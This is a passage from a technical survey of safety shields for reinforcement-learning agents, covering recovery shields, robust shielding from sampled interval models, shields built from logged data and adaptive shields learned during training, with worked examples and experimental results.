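| Balance a pole | 200.0 (1.000) | 200.0 (1.000) | 188.0 (0.910) |
| Balance a pole, with a different reward | 30.7 (1.000) | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Drive up a mountain without hitting a wall behind | 91.3 (1.000) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Reach a goal past an obstacle (second layout) | 22.9 (1.000) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
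| Hop on one leg without falling | 1,000 (1.000) | 1,005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

The comparison is uneven because the other two methods are given less prior knowledge. Two older shields given the exact dynamics were also completely safe, in versions of the tasks without noise or disturbances. On the second pole task, one of them earned 65.1, about twice as much as the recovery shield.

The hopping robot's invariant set was so small that the shield rejected the agent's action at every step. The backup policy was therefore in control the whole time, and it earned the robot's 1,000 points for staying upright. The researchers checked the set with only 256 simulated runs for each candidate size. Even if all 256 succeed, the failure rate could still be about 1%, a hundred times the tolerance for a single step.

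The safety figures are from the end of training. Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary violations early on, when the Gaussian processes were not yet accurate. Training also begins with a store of random experience that someone must collect. The backup policy can therefore provide safety from the first step, but only while it is in control, because the agent's own actions are not protected until the predictions are reliable. An engineer could let the backup policy act alone at first, but the pole would then stay almost upright, so the data would contain little information about how it moves when it tips further.

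If the backup controller is faulty, the shield has no other way to keep the system safe. For example, if a motor has worn out since the engineer designed the controller, the set may no longer be invariant, so the system could leave it even with the backup in control.

### A model of the robot but not of its surroundings

A robot's manufacturer usually knows how the robot moves but not where its owner will put the furniture. Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024), in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Navigation Tasks*, build a shield for this case. For a wheeled robot at position (x, y) with heading θ, forward speed v and turning speed ω, the model is

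x′ = x + v · cos θ · Δt

y′ = y + v · sin θ · Δt

θ′ = θ + ω · Δt,

where Δt is the length of a step. The robot detects obstacles with a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, in this case 100 of them spread over a full circle. The shield divides the circle into four sectors and uses the nearest reading in each.

The shield uses model predictive control. At every step, the computer plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first one, and plans again. In an ordinary shield of this type, the computer looks for the movement closest to the agent's proposal that keeps every predicted position at least a distance d_min from each obstacle. This rule can be so strict that the computer finds no solution or the robot makes little progress.

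Dawood and colleagues replace the strict rule with a cost:

cost = (difference from the agent's action) + w₁/d₁ + w₂/d₂ + w₃/d₃ + w₄/d₄,

where dᵢ is the predicted distance to the obstacle in sector i and wᵢ is its weight. The formula leaves out a term that keeps later movements small. With a weight of 1, an obstacle 2 metres away adds 0.5 to the cost, and one 10 centimetres away adds 10. Approaching an obstacle becomes expensive, but the shield no longer forbids it.

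A second learning agent, the supervisor, sets the weights at every step. It receives a large penalty if the robot collides or gets stuck. Otherwise, it receives a small penalty for departing from the first agent's action, and this penalty grows with the distance from the nearest obstacle. The model of the robot stays fixed. "Dynamic" in the title refers to the changing weights, but the shield is also dynamic in the sense used here, because the supervisor learns from experience how to set the weights. It therefore has to learn partly from collisions, and the researchers stored each collision several times to make it learn faster.

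The robot trained for a million steps in three simulated environments, with three runs in each. The simplest environment had five pillars, and the hardest had eight pillars and eight L-shaped walls. The new shield had close to zero collisions in total, while some methods without a shield had up to 200. An ordinary shield with strict limits and hand-tuned weights had no collisions, but it reached the fewest goals of any method in the two harder environments.

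The new shield is therefore slightly less safe but performs better. The paper's main measure, goals reached per collision, makes this easy to overlook. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers count zero collisions as one, so a method with one collision scores the same as a method with none if both reach the same number of goals.

Knowing how the robot itself moves can be enough for a stronger guarantee. The shield of Corsi and colleagues, described earlier, treats everything outside the robot's field of view as an obstacle. If the model of the robot's movements is correct, the obstacles stand still, and the sensor detects every obstacle in view, the robot can avoid collisions from the first step, although it may get stuck.

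Those conditions can fail in an ordinary room. With 100 beams, neighbouring beams are about 13 centimetres apart at a distance of 2 metres, so a table leg could stand between them. Moving obstacles require a larger margin. The robot in the navigation experiments makes five decisions a second, so at 1 metre per second it travels 20 centimetres between decisions. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 30 centimetres in that time. A model of the robot alone doesn't cover the person's movement, so the designer also needs a limit on how fast other things can move.

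### The guarantee that each kind of knowledge supports

The table includes two kinds of knowledge that later sections examine: samples from a simulator and a known transition graph.

| What the designer knows | Guarantee at the first step | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to safety | None | Not applicable |
| A set of safe actions | Safe if the agent takes only those actions | An unsafe action in the set |
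| A safe starting set and a limit on how fast safety changes | Safe with probability at least 1 − δ, including while the set grows | A limit that is too low, or a kernel that is too smooth |
| A backup policy and its invariant set | Safe while the backup is in control; the agent's own actions also need an accurate learned model | A set that is not really invariant, or overconfident predictions |
| The robot's own dynamics and reliable sensors | No collisions with stationary obstacles, if the shield treats unseen space as blocked | Moving obstacles, or obstacles that the sensors miss |
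| Samples from a simulator | A limit on risk that holds with a stated confidence | A simulator that differs from the real system |
| The transition graph | No violation of an absolute rule, if the agent starts in the winning region | A possible outcome missing from the graph |

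## Collecting data first and building the shield from it

A designer who does not know a system's transition probabilities can often estimate them before training begins, from a simulator or from records of earlier operation. The estimates contain errors, and a shield that ignores these errors may let dangerous actions through. Robust shielding, the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, allows for them in three steps:

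1. The computer samples every action in every state and puts an interval around each transition probability.
2. It calculates the risk of each action under the worst probabilities within those intervals.
3. The agent receives a budget of permitted risk, which the shield updates at every step.

The first two steps finish before training starts, and the intervals stay the same afterwards.

### An interval around each probability

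Suppose a drone flies north from the same cell n times and the wind blows it into a building k times. The obvious estimate of the crash probability is k/n. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every crash probability that is compatible with this count. It excludes a probability as too high if it makes the chance of k or fewer crashes less than τ/2, and as too low if it makes the chance of k or more crashes less than τ/2. The interval contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − τ.

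With τ = 0.05, 10 crashes in 100 flights give an interval from 4.9% to 17.6%, and 100 crashes in 1,000 flights give a narrower interval, from 8.2% to 12.0%.

If there are no crashes, the lower bound is zero. The chance of seeing no crash in n flights is (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the true probability, so the upper bound is the P for which this equals τ/2:

P = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n).

The table compares this bound with the one from Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that adds a margin of √(ln(2/τ)/2n) on each side of the estimate.

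| Flights without a crash | Upper bound, Clopper-Pearson | Upper bound, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 31% | 43% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 13.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 4.3% |
| 20,000 | 0.018% | 0.96% |

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares several such formulas and finds that Clopper-Pearson works best for probabilities close to 0 or 1, so it suits rare accidents. Clopper-Pearson needs about 370 flights without a crash to bring the upper bound down to 1%, while Hoeffding's inequality needs more than 18,000.

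These figures give 95% confidence in a single interval, but the shield relies on all of them at once. With ψ transitions, the chance that at least one interval misses the true probability is at most ψ·τ, so an overall confidence of 95% requires

τ = 0.05/ψ.

One of the test environments is a grid with 225 cells and five actions. If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, ψ is 225² · 5 = 253,125, and τ has to be about 0.0000002. The upper bound after 1,000 samples without a crash then rises from 0.37% to 1.6%. The increase is modest for so many intervals because the bound depends on τ only through its logarithm.

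The result is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which is a bound that holds with a stated confidence after a finite number of samples. Meggendorfer and colleagues show how to get tighter bounds from the same data. For example, if an action has only two possible outcomes, one interval is enough because the two probabilities add up to one. In their experiments, such simplifications and better formulas together reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100.

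### Transitions that never appear in the data

The upper bound on the crash probability never reaches zero, however many harmless flights the drone makes. Even a small bound matters, because the worst case assumes that probability at every step. If each step had a 0.37% chance of causing a crash, the risk over 200 steps would be about 52%. Over an unlimited run it would be 100%, so no shield could meet any lower limit.

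The designer can solve this problem by supplying the transition graph. The computer then sets the probability of every impossible transition to exactly zero and estimates only the others.

A weaker kind of prior knowledge is a minimum probability, p_min, for every possible transition. The computer adds up the lower bounds on the probabilities of the outcomes it has seen. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, less than p_min is left for any other outcome, so the computer can rule out all unseen outcomes with the stated confidence.

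For example, suppose p_min is 0.05 and τ is 0.05 for each interval. If an action always leads to the same cell, the lower bound exceeds 95% after 72 samples, and the list of outcomes is complete. If the action leads to two cells equally often, each lower bound has to exceed 47.5%, which takes almost 1,600 samples.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) uses a count that does not depend on how the samples divide among the outcomes. A transition with a probability of at least p_min stays unseen in n samples with a probability of at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To limit this chance to δ, the computer needs

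n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

samples, which is 59 if both numbers are 0.05. With either test, p_min has to come from the designer. If a gust that wrecks the drone occurs once in 1,000 flights and the designer has set p_min to 0.05, the computer will probably classify the gust as impossible.

### Calculating the worst case

The intervals turn the MDP into an interval MDP, in which each transition has a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. An interval MDP is one kind of robust MDP, a model that contains a set of possible transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model as a game in which the agent chooses an action, then an adversary called nature chooses the probabilities from the set.

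Let β(s) be the lowest risk of a violation that the agent can achieve from state s if nature always chooses the worst probabilities. It is 1 in a bad state, and otherwise

β(s) = minₐ max Σ μ(s′) · β(s′),

where the maximum covers every distribution μ that the intervals allow. Robust value iteration applies this formula to all the states again and again until the values settle. The shield can also use values slightly above the exact ones, as long as another round would not increase any of them.

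Nature's best choice is easy to find. Suppose that flying north has three possible outcomes:

- a clear cell, with a probability of 70% to 90% and no further risk
- a narrow cell, with a probability of 5% to 25% and a risk of 0.2 from there
- a building, with a probability of 1% to 8% and a risk of 1

The lower bounds add up to 76%, which leaves 24% to distribute. Nature gives as much as possible to the worst outcome, so the building rises to 8%. The remaining 17% goes to the narrow cell, which rises to 22%, and the clear cell stays at 70%. The worst-case risk is

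0.08 · 1 + 0.22 · 0.2 + 0.70 · 0 = 0.124.

If the drone reached the three cells in 82%, 14% and 4% of the samples, a shield based on these frequencies alone would put the risk at 0.068. With a limit of 0.1, this shield would allow the action, while the robust shield would block it.

Nature has more freedom in this game than a real environment does. It can choose new probabilities each time the agent returns to a state, but Suilen and colleagues cite a proof that this does not change the worst-case value in models such as interval MDPs. It can also choose the probabilities for each state separately, which can make the shield more cautious than necessary. Suppose the same wind pushes the drone towards a building in one cell and away from a building in another. Nature can choose a strong wind in the first cell and a weak one in the second, although the real wind is the same in both. Accounting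 for arbitrary links between the probabilities is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for it.

### The violation budget

The per-step threshold described earlier does not limit the total risk of a run. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit it with a violation budget y. It starts at p, the permitted probability of a violation over the whole run. When the agent proposes an action a, it also assigns a budget v(s′) to each possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal if

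v(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every next state s′, and

max Σ μ(s′) · v(s′) ≤ y,

where the maximum again covers every distribution that the intervals allow for a. By the first condition, the agent always has enough budget left to continue as safely as possible. By the second, the average budget never rises, even in the worst case. The budget can grow on one branch only if it shrinks on another.

This limits the total risk to p. The average budget starts at p and cannot rise, and it is always at least the probability of a violation because the budget in a bad state is always 1.

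The three-state example from the section on known models shows how the budget works. The agent can take an optional risk of 0.1 in each of the first two states, then faces an unavoidable risk of 0.1, and the limit is 0.2. If it takes the first risk, the second condition becomes

0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · v ≤ 0.2,

so the budget in the second state is at most 0.111. Another risky action there would need 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the agent skips the first risk, it keeps the full 0.2 and can take the second one. The shield also accepts random choices. With a budget of 0.111, the agent may take the second risk about 12% of the time, which brings the total risk to exactly 0.2.

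The budget also avoids the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, in which chance sends the agent to one of two states and the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in the other. Under robust shielding, the agent must divide the budget between the states before it knows which one it will reach. An agent that would take the bad action only in the second state gives that state a budget of 1 and the first state a budget of 0.

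A learning algorithm would have to choose these amounts along with its actions, which makes the task harder. The researchers' software therefore raises the budgets of all the next states above β by the same margin. In the example, both states would receive a budget of 0.5, and the agent could take the bad action half the time in either state. This is still safe, but the agent can no longer always take the bad action in one state and never take it in the other.

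### What the theorems guarantee

The soundness theorem states that every policy the shield permits violates safety in the real system with probability at most p. It requires that the true probabilities lie within the intervals, that the abstraction is valid and finite, and that the worst-case risk from the starting state is at most p. Under these conditions, the shield always has something to permit, and the guarantee holds during and after training.

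The limit p and the 95% confidence are separate. In up to 5% of cases the data are misleading and the theorem promises nothing. If p is also 0.05, the chance of a violation in a run, taking both into account, is at most

0.05 + 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.0975.

The limit also applies to each run separately, so an agent that trains for 10,000 runs with p = 0.05 could cause 500 violations on average even if all the intervals are correct.

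A second theorem bounds how much reward the agent loses because of the shield, compared with the best safe policy in the real system. The loss shrinks as the intervals narrow and as the computed values of β approach the exact ones. The theorem also requires that the reward be bounded and that the worst-case risk from the start be strictly below p.

The abstraction must also include everything that is random. In the Pacman experiment, the abstraction leaves out the coins, which is acceptable because Pacman's past positions determine which ones are left. In one of the media streaming tasks, the abstraction omits a data buffer that fills and empties at random, so the near-optimality theorem doesn't apply, although the soundness theorem does.

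One version of the bound also depends on the longest expected time until a run is either settled as safe or ends in a violation. The paper's general estimate of this time is already 100 billion steps with ten states and a smallest probability of 0.1. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that the loss eventually disappears than as a guide to how many samples a designer needs.

### Results in six test environments

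Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested robust shielding in two versions of each of three environments.

| Environment | Safety rule | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast setting at most 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, second version | Keep a randomly changing danger level at or below 20 | 0.5 |
| Grid with bombs | Never enter a bomb cell | 0.5 |
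| Grid with bombs, second version | After a bomb cell, reach a medic cell within ten steps and stay for another step | 0.99 |
| Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 0.95 |
| Pacman on a slippery map | Never meet the ghost | 0.5 |

The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state, with an overall confidence of 95%, and repeated each training run with three random seeds. They compared two robust shields with a shield that used the true probabilities and one that used point estimates, which are the observed frequencies without intervals. One robust shield used a known transition graph, and the other used a known minimum probability.

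With small and moderate samples, the shield based on point estimates often failed to meet the required probability, although its agents earned high rewards. Much of this failure was due to chance. An outcome with a 5% probability is missing from a set of ten samples about 60% of the time, and the shield then treats it as impossible.

In the experiments, the robust shields met the required probability, usually by a wide margin when there were few samples, but their agents earned less reward. On the slippery Pacman map, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that the computer could not build a robust shield. With more samples, the agents' rewards approached those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities.

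The safety measurements are less precise than the theorem. Each evaluation consisted of 15 episodes, and by the Clopper-Pearson formula, even a perfect score is compatible with a true safety probability as low as 78%. Four of the six tasks also allowed half of all runs to fail. The experiments show clearly that point estimates are risky, but the evidence that the robust shields are safe comes mainly from the proof.

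### Who bears the risk of collecting the data

The guarantee applies only after the samples have been collected. This was harmless in the experiments because a simulator supplied them. Outside a simulator, an action that causes a crash 10% of the time would cause about 2,000 crashes in 20,000 samples. For the grid with bombs, collecting 20,000 samples per state and action would also require 22.5 million transitions, which would take about 260 days at one per second.

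The method also needs a simulator that can start in any state, which Brorholt and colleagues call a settable simulator. Many systems can only start from a fixed state, so reaching a rare state may take many runs, and the method gets no samples from states the agent never reaches.

Samples collected in a simulator estimate the simulator's probabilities, which may differ from the real system's. If a simulated car skids in 2% of bends and the real car in 6%, further samples only narrow the interval around 2%, and the 95% confidence does not apply to the real car. The designer needs separate evidence that the simulator matches the real car.

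### Shields from logged data

Logged data come from the real system, and the risk of collecting them has already been taken. Galesloot and colleagues use such data for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed dataset and doesn't act until its policy is finished. The designer knows the transition graph and which states are unsafe. The method builds an interval MDP from the log and blocks every action whose worst-case risk exceeds the per-step threshold θ.

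The researchers combine the shield with an existing algorithm, SPIBB ("safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping"). Here "safe" means that the new policy is unlikely to do much worse than the old one, called the baseline. SPIBB changes the baseline only where the log contains enough examples and copies it everywhere else, including any dangerous actions.

The baseline does not have to be safe, because the shield first blocks its unsafe actions and divides their probability equally among the permitted ones. For example, if the baseline goes left 50% of the time, straight on 30% and right 20%, and the shield blocks going right, the probabilities become 60% for left and 40% for straight on.

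A log contains few examples of anything the previous operator avoided. Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of 22 percentage points after 100 records if the graph has 800 transitions and the overall confidence is 90%. An outcome that never occurred in those records could therefore have a probability of up to 22%. If it leads straight to an unsafe state, a shield with a 20% threshold blocks the action. A Clopper-Pearson interval with the same confidence would put the limit at about 9%, and the shield would allow the action if it had no other risks. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter intervals are possible but say they use Hoeffding's inequality for simplicity.

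A log can also be misleading if it omits something that influenced the operator. If drivers took a bend fast only on dry roads and the log does not record the weather, fast driving will look equally safe in the rain.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, running each experiment 1,000 times. Shielding generally improved the performance of SPIBB and a second algorithm when data were scarce, and made little difference with large datasets. The biggest difference was in a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, where the average of the worst ten shielded runs was better than the average of all the unshielded runs.

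On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, shielded policies avoided the holes but never reached the goal when the datasets were small. The unshielded policies did not reach the goal either, and some of their actions risked falling into a hole.

The researchers judged safety from the average reward. Only unsafe states had negative rewards, so a negative average proves that a policy sometimes reaches one. A policy with a positive average may still reach unsafe states, because the reward for reaching the goal can outweigh occasional falls.

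More data sometimes made the shielded baseline worse. The threshold θ stayed the same while the intervals narrowed, so the worst-case risks fell and the shield allowed more actions. With little data, the wide intervals had provided an unintended safety margin. A designer who chooses θ on a small dataset may therefore have to lower it as the dataset grows.

The logs in these tests covered the dangers unusually well. The baseline acted at random half the time in three of the benchmarks and 95% of the time in the fourth, where a boat has to stay close to a waterfall without going over. Few real operators would act this way, and a careful operator's log would contain little about risky actions. The shield would therefore block most of them for lack of evidence, including some that are harmless. Identifying the harmless ones requires trying them, so Brorholt and colleagues let the agent do this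 under a shield whose intervals they revise during training.

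## Learning transition probabilities while the agent trains

A designer may know every possible outcome of each action but not how often each outcome occurs. Without a simulator or a useful log, the agent then has to gather this data in the real system while it learns its task. Brorholt and colleagues developed adaptive probabilistic shielding for this case. They want few accidents during training and a final policy that meets a safety threshold and earns a high reward. Avoiding accidents during training conflicts with the other two aims, because a cautious agent may never discover that an unfamiliar route is faster, or even safer, than the one it knows.

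### The training loop

The designer supplies the transition graph and the safety specification. The computer begins with a count of zero for every transition, and the agent begins with no experience. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The computer estimates the transition probabilities from the counts.
2. It computes a shield from the estimate, using the θ and κ rules described earlier for known models.
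3. The agent trains for u episodes. At each step it takes a random action with probability ε, and otherwise the action it rates best among those the shield allows.
4. After every step, the computer adds one to the count of the transition that occurred, and the agent updates its estimates of future reward.

In the main experiments, u was 1,000 and ε was 0.05. The shield looked 100 steps ahead, with a risk threshold θ of 0.05 and a fallback margin κ of 0.01.

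The counts depend on where the agent goes, but they can still be used to estimate transition probabilities. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to treat each try of an action in a given state as an independent experiment. A state that the agent seldom visits therefore yields few samples, but each one is as informative as a sample from a simulator.

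The first shield is built without any data. Brorholt and colleagues call it the most conservative one, and under the worst-case assumption it classifies almost every action as unsafe. It can still allow many of these actions. If the worst-case probability of staying safe is close to zero for every action in a state, all the probabilities lie within κ of the highest, so the fallback rule allows every action. Before the first update, the shield therefore protects the agent only where the transition graph alone shows that some actions are safer than others.

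### Three ways to estimate a probability

Suppose an action either succeeds or causes an accident, and the designer limits the probability of an accident to 10%. So far, the action has caused k accidents in N tries, a rate of 5%. Whether the shield allows the action depends on N and on the estimator. Brorholt and colleagues compare three estimators.

The simplest is a point estimate, a single number that combines the counts with a prior. If the prior is worth ten imaginary observations of each outcome, the estimated risk is

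(k + 10)/(N + 20).

Five accidents in 100 tries give an estimate of 12.5%, so the shield still blocks the action. The estimate falls to the limit after 160 tries. A point estimate includes no measure of its possible error, which is why shields built on point estimates failed so often in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' experiments.

The second estimator puts a PAC interval around the observed frequency, using the Hoeffding margin from the previous section, as Galesloot and colleagues do for logged data. If the permitted probability of error for one interval is 0.001, the margin is 19.5 percentage points after 100 tries and 1.95 after 10,000, so a hundred times as much data makes the interval only ten times narrower. The upper end of the interval is 24.5% after 100 tries and falls to the 10% limit after about 1,520.

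The third estimator, linearly updated intervals, comes from Suilen and colleagues. It starts from a prior interval [a, b] and a prior strength, which states how many observations the prior is worth. In the experiments the strength was itself a range, from 5 to 10. As long as the observed frequencies lie within the current intervals, the new bounds are

(10·a + k)/(10 + N) and (10·b + k)/(10 + N).

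If the frequencies contradict the intervals, the formula uses 5 instead of 10, which gives the prior less weight. Starting from an interval of practically 0 to 1, five accidents in 100 tries give bounds of 4.5% and 13.6%. At the same accident rate, the upper bound reaches the limit after 180 tries.

| Estimator | Estimated risk after 100 tries | After 10,000 tries | Tries until the upper value reaches 10% |
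|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 12.5% | 5.1% | 160 |
| PAC interval | 0% to 24.5% | 3.1% to 6.9% | About 1,520 |
| Linearly updated interval | 4.5% to 13.6% | 5.0% to 5.1% | 180 |

The third method narrows its interval too quickly to be reliable. If the true risk is 5%, chance typically shifts the observed frequency by about 0.2 percentage points after 10,000 tries, but the interval is only 0.1 points wide. It therefore contains the true risk less than one time in five. Of the three estimators, only PAC intervals have a statistical guarantee for finite data. Brorholt and colleagues nevertheless use linearly updated intervals as their default.

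The PAC guarantee's stated confidence applies to one set of intervals, but a training run of 10,000 episodes with an update every 1,000 produces ten sets. To cover all of them, the designer has to divide the permitted error among the updates. With a tenth of the permitted error, the margin after 100 tries widens only slightly, from 0.195 to 0.223. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the number of samples is fixed in advance, whereas here an early accident can change how often the agent tries the action again. A strict guarantee would have to hold for every number of samples the agent might end up with.

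All three estimates converge to the true probabilities if the number of visits to every transition grows without limit. A shield can prevent this growth, because the agent collects no data from actions the shield blocks.

### Robust and optimistic shields

When transition probabilities are given as intervals, a robust shield uses the worst values the intervals allow, and an optimistic shield uses the best.

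After 100 tries in the example, the lower end of the PAC interval is nearly zero, so an optimistic shield allows the action, but a robust one blocks it. After 10,000 tries, the whole interval is below the limit, so both shields allow it.

The optimistic shield makes the opposite mistake by allowing dangerous actions for too long. Suppose an action causes an accident in 15% of tries, above the limit of 10%. The shield blocks it only when the lower end of the interval passes 10%. This takes about 1,520 tries and 228 accidents with PAC intervals, but about 20 tries and three accidents with linearly updated intervals. The choice of estimator can therefore matter as much as the choice between a cautious and an optimistic shield.

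Suilen and colleagues explore optimistically, to learn quickly, and then compute a robust policy from the resulting intervals. This is sensible if sampling does no harm, and they assume they can sample freely. Brorholt and colleagues cannot assume this, because in their setting accidents during exploration are real.

### Why a blocked action can stay blocked

A robust shield tends to stop the agent from collecting the data that would show a blocked action is acceptable. In the example, the shield blocks the action after 100 tries because the upper end of the PAC interval is 24.5%. The agent would need about 1,420 more tries to show that the action is acceptable. If the agent always obeys the shield, it never makes those tries, so the interval never narrows.

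A rule that looks only at the upper bound also can't distinguish a dangerous action from one the agent has rarely tried. An action with 2,250 accidents in 10,000 tries has the same upper bound as the first action, 24.5%. The shield should block it because it almost certainly violates the limit. The first action's bound is that high only because the agent has tried it so little.

An optimistic shield avoids most of this problem, but bad luck can still make it overestimate a risk. Suppose an action with a true risk of 5% has been tried eight times by the first update, with two accidents. The chance of at least two accidents in eight tries is about 6%. With linearly updated intervals, the lower bound on the action's risk is then 2/18, or 11%, so even the optimistic shield blocks it. Good luck does less lasting damage, because the agent keeps trying an action that looks safe and so discovers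 its true risk.

Robust shielding from a simulator does not run into this deadlock, since the computer samples every action whether or not it looks dangerous.

### Letting random exploration ignore the shield

Brorholt and colleagues resolve the deadlock by letting the agent's random actions bypass the shield. With probability ε, the agent chooses at random among all actions, including those the shield blocks, and on the remaining steps it chooses only among the actions the shield allows.

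This supplies the missing data slowly. If a state has four actions and ε is 0.05, the agent tries a particular blocked action in 1.25% of its visits. In the example, the agent would need about 114,000 visits to that state to collect the 1,420 samples missing for a PAC interval, and it would have about 71 accidents in the process. A linearly updated interval needs 80 more samples, which would take 6,400 visits and lead to about four accidents.

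The random actions also rule out a strict safety guarantee during training. In a 100-step episode, the agent takes five random actions on average, and only 0.6% of such episodes have none. Many random actions are harmless, but if one of the agent's four possible moves leads off a cliff, the agent will still step off in one visit out of eighty on average, even if the shield has complete information about the cliff.

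The researchers also tested a variant in which random actions had to come from the shield's list. The agent generally stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. This did not significantly change the reward in environments where that route was good enough, but it kept the agent from finding better routes in two environments, a grid with a predator and a course near a gravity well.

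A designer could make exploration more efficient by directing it at actions with little data instead of choosing actions at random. Brorholt and colleagues leave this to future work, along with a shield that is optimistic at first and raises its safety threshold later.

### The five test environments

The experiments used five simulated environments, each with 202 to 2,000 states, and covered 21 configurations of the method. The researchers repeated every run 100 times.

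- In the aircraft environment, the agent must keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
- In the antlion environment, an ant has to get past a stationary predator and may slip towards it, more often the closer it is.
- The sinkholes environment has several goals and several holes, and the agent sometimes slips in a random direction.
- At the crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and one that pays more but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. It then follows the road for 100 steps.
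- In the gravity environment, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in. Later checkpoints are more dangerous.

For comparison, the researchers trained one agent without a shield, penalized for accidents, and another with a shield computed from the true probabilities. They calculated the risk of each final policy with a model checker and measured its reward over 1,000 episodes.

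The shield made the largest difference at the crossroads and in the gravity environment. The default adaptive shield reduced the share of episodes in which the final policy was unsafe from 40.1% to 0.0% at the crossroads and from 99.2% to about 4% in the gravity environment. In most environments, the agent with the adaptive shield had about as many accidents during training as the agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

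Brorholt and colleagues explain that the unshielded agents did so badly because frequent rewards outweighed the penalties. The discount factor of 0.9 used in the experiments may also have contributed. It reduces a penalty 75 steps ahead to 0.04% of its weight, so an agent choosing a road could hardly take a distant accident into account. With a higher discount factor, an unshielded agent might have compared better with the shielded ones.

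Shielding reduced reward considerably in the gravity environment. The average reward was 30.35 without a shield, 19.86 with a shield that used the true probabilities, and 8.27 with the default adaptive shield. The last two policies were about equally safe, so most of the difference in reward between them comes from not knowing the probabilities. With robust PAC intervals, which need more data, the final policy had no unsafe episodes, but its average reward was −2.56.

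Point estimates had a different weakness. In the antlion environment, the agent shielded with them almost never left the area around its starting point, while agents shielded with either kind of robust interval found the goal along a few narrow paths.

### When a robust shield is not safer

In the aircraft environment, robust shields did not produce safer policies than the alternatives. With the default shield, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe, although θ was 5%. The agent was slightly less safe than the one whose shield used the true probabilities but earned slightly more reward.

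A comparison of two routes shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent has taken the first route 5,000 times with 400 accidents, and the second route 50 times with two accidents. The observed risks are 8% and 4%, so the second route is probably better. The linearly updated intervals are

first route: 8.0% to 8.2%

second route: 3.3% to 20%.

Both upper bounds exceed the 5% threshold, so the robust shield falls back on the κ rule. It allows only the first route because its worst-case risk is lower. An optimistic shield uses the lower bounds, so it allows the second route and blocks the first.

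Similarly, the agent in the experiment found an imperfect route early and visited it often, which narrowed the intervals there and made the route look safe compared with less familiar ones. The robust shield then kept the agent on that route. The shield used the fallback rule most of the time in this environment because another plane that moves at random takes more data to model than a stationary obstacle.

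Because of the fallback, the risk can also exceed θ even if the estimates are perfect. Heck and colleagues suggest combining learned models with their shields, which limit the total risk, if formal guarantees on the models' accuracy are available. PAC intervals could provide such guarantees, unlike linearly updated intervals.

### How often to update the shield

Each shield update changes the set of actions the agent may take, so its policy may suddenly no longer suit the allowed actions. The first update has the largest effect, because it replaces a shield built without data. In the antlion, sinkholes and gravity environments, the reward dropped at the first update and recovered as the agent adapted.

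The table gives the average reward for four update intervals, with the share of unsafe episodes in brackets. The interval made no difference at the crossroads.

| Environment | Every 250 episodes | Every 500 episodes | Every 1,000 episodes | Every 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 (12.9%) | 14.99 (10.5%) | 14.89 (8.3%) | 14.72 (7.0%) |
| Antlion | −10.74 (9.7%) | −10.46 (11.0%) | 5.27 (4.5%) | 6.06 (4.0%) |
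| Sinkholes | 78.71 (5.4%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 57.93 (3.6%) |
| Gravity | −2.32 (0.0%) | 2.95 (1.9%) | 8.27 (3.9%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

Frequent updates made the aircraft and the ant less safe. This is probably because the permissive phase before the first update ends sooner, so the agent has tried fewer routes when the shield starts to restrict it and may be stuck with a poor one. In the gravity environment, the same restriction made the agent safer because the rewards lie close to the danger, but the agent also collected less reward. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single update interval is best. Updates also take more computation than any other part of the method, which is another reason to limit their frequency.

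More data improved some estimates more than others. The average error over all transitions fell most at the first update and only slowly afterwards, because the agent kept returning to the same parts of the environment. This is partly desirable, since estimating every transition accurately would require the agent to take the dangerous ones many times.

### How far ahead the shield must look

The horizon h had almost no effect on the risk in the aircraft environment, where an episode lasts only 20 steps. It was decisive in two others:

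| Horizon | Crossroads, unsafe episodes | Gravity, unsafe episodes | Gravity, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, a shield with a horizon of 75 steps was no better than no shield. Most of the danger must lie more than 75 steps ahead, because a steady risk that added up to 40% over 100 steps would exceed the 5% threshold within 11 steps. Once the agent has chosen the dangerous road, the shield cannot send it back. In the gravity environment, the risk builds up more gradually, so each extension of the horizon made the agent safer but reduced its reward.

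The designer therefore has to know roughly how long a danger can take to appear. The transition graph can help because it shows how many steps separate each state from the nearest unsafe one.

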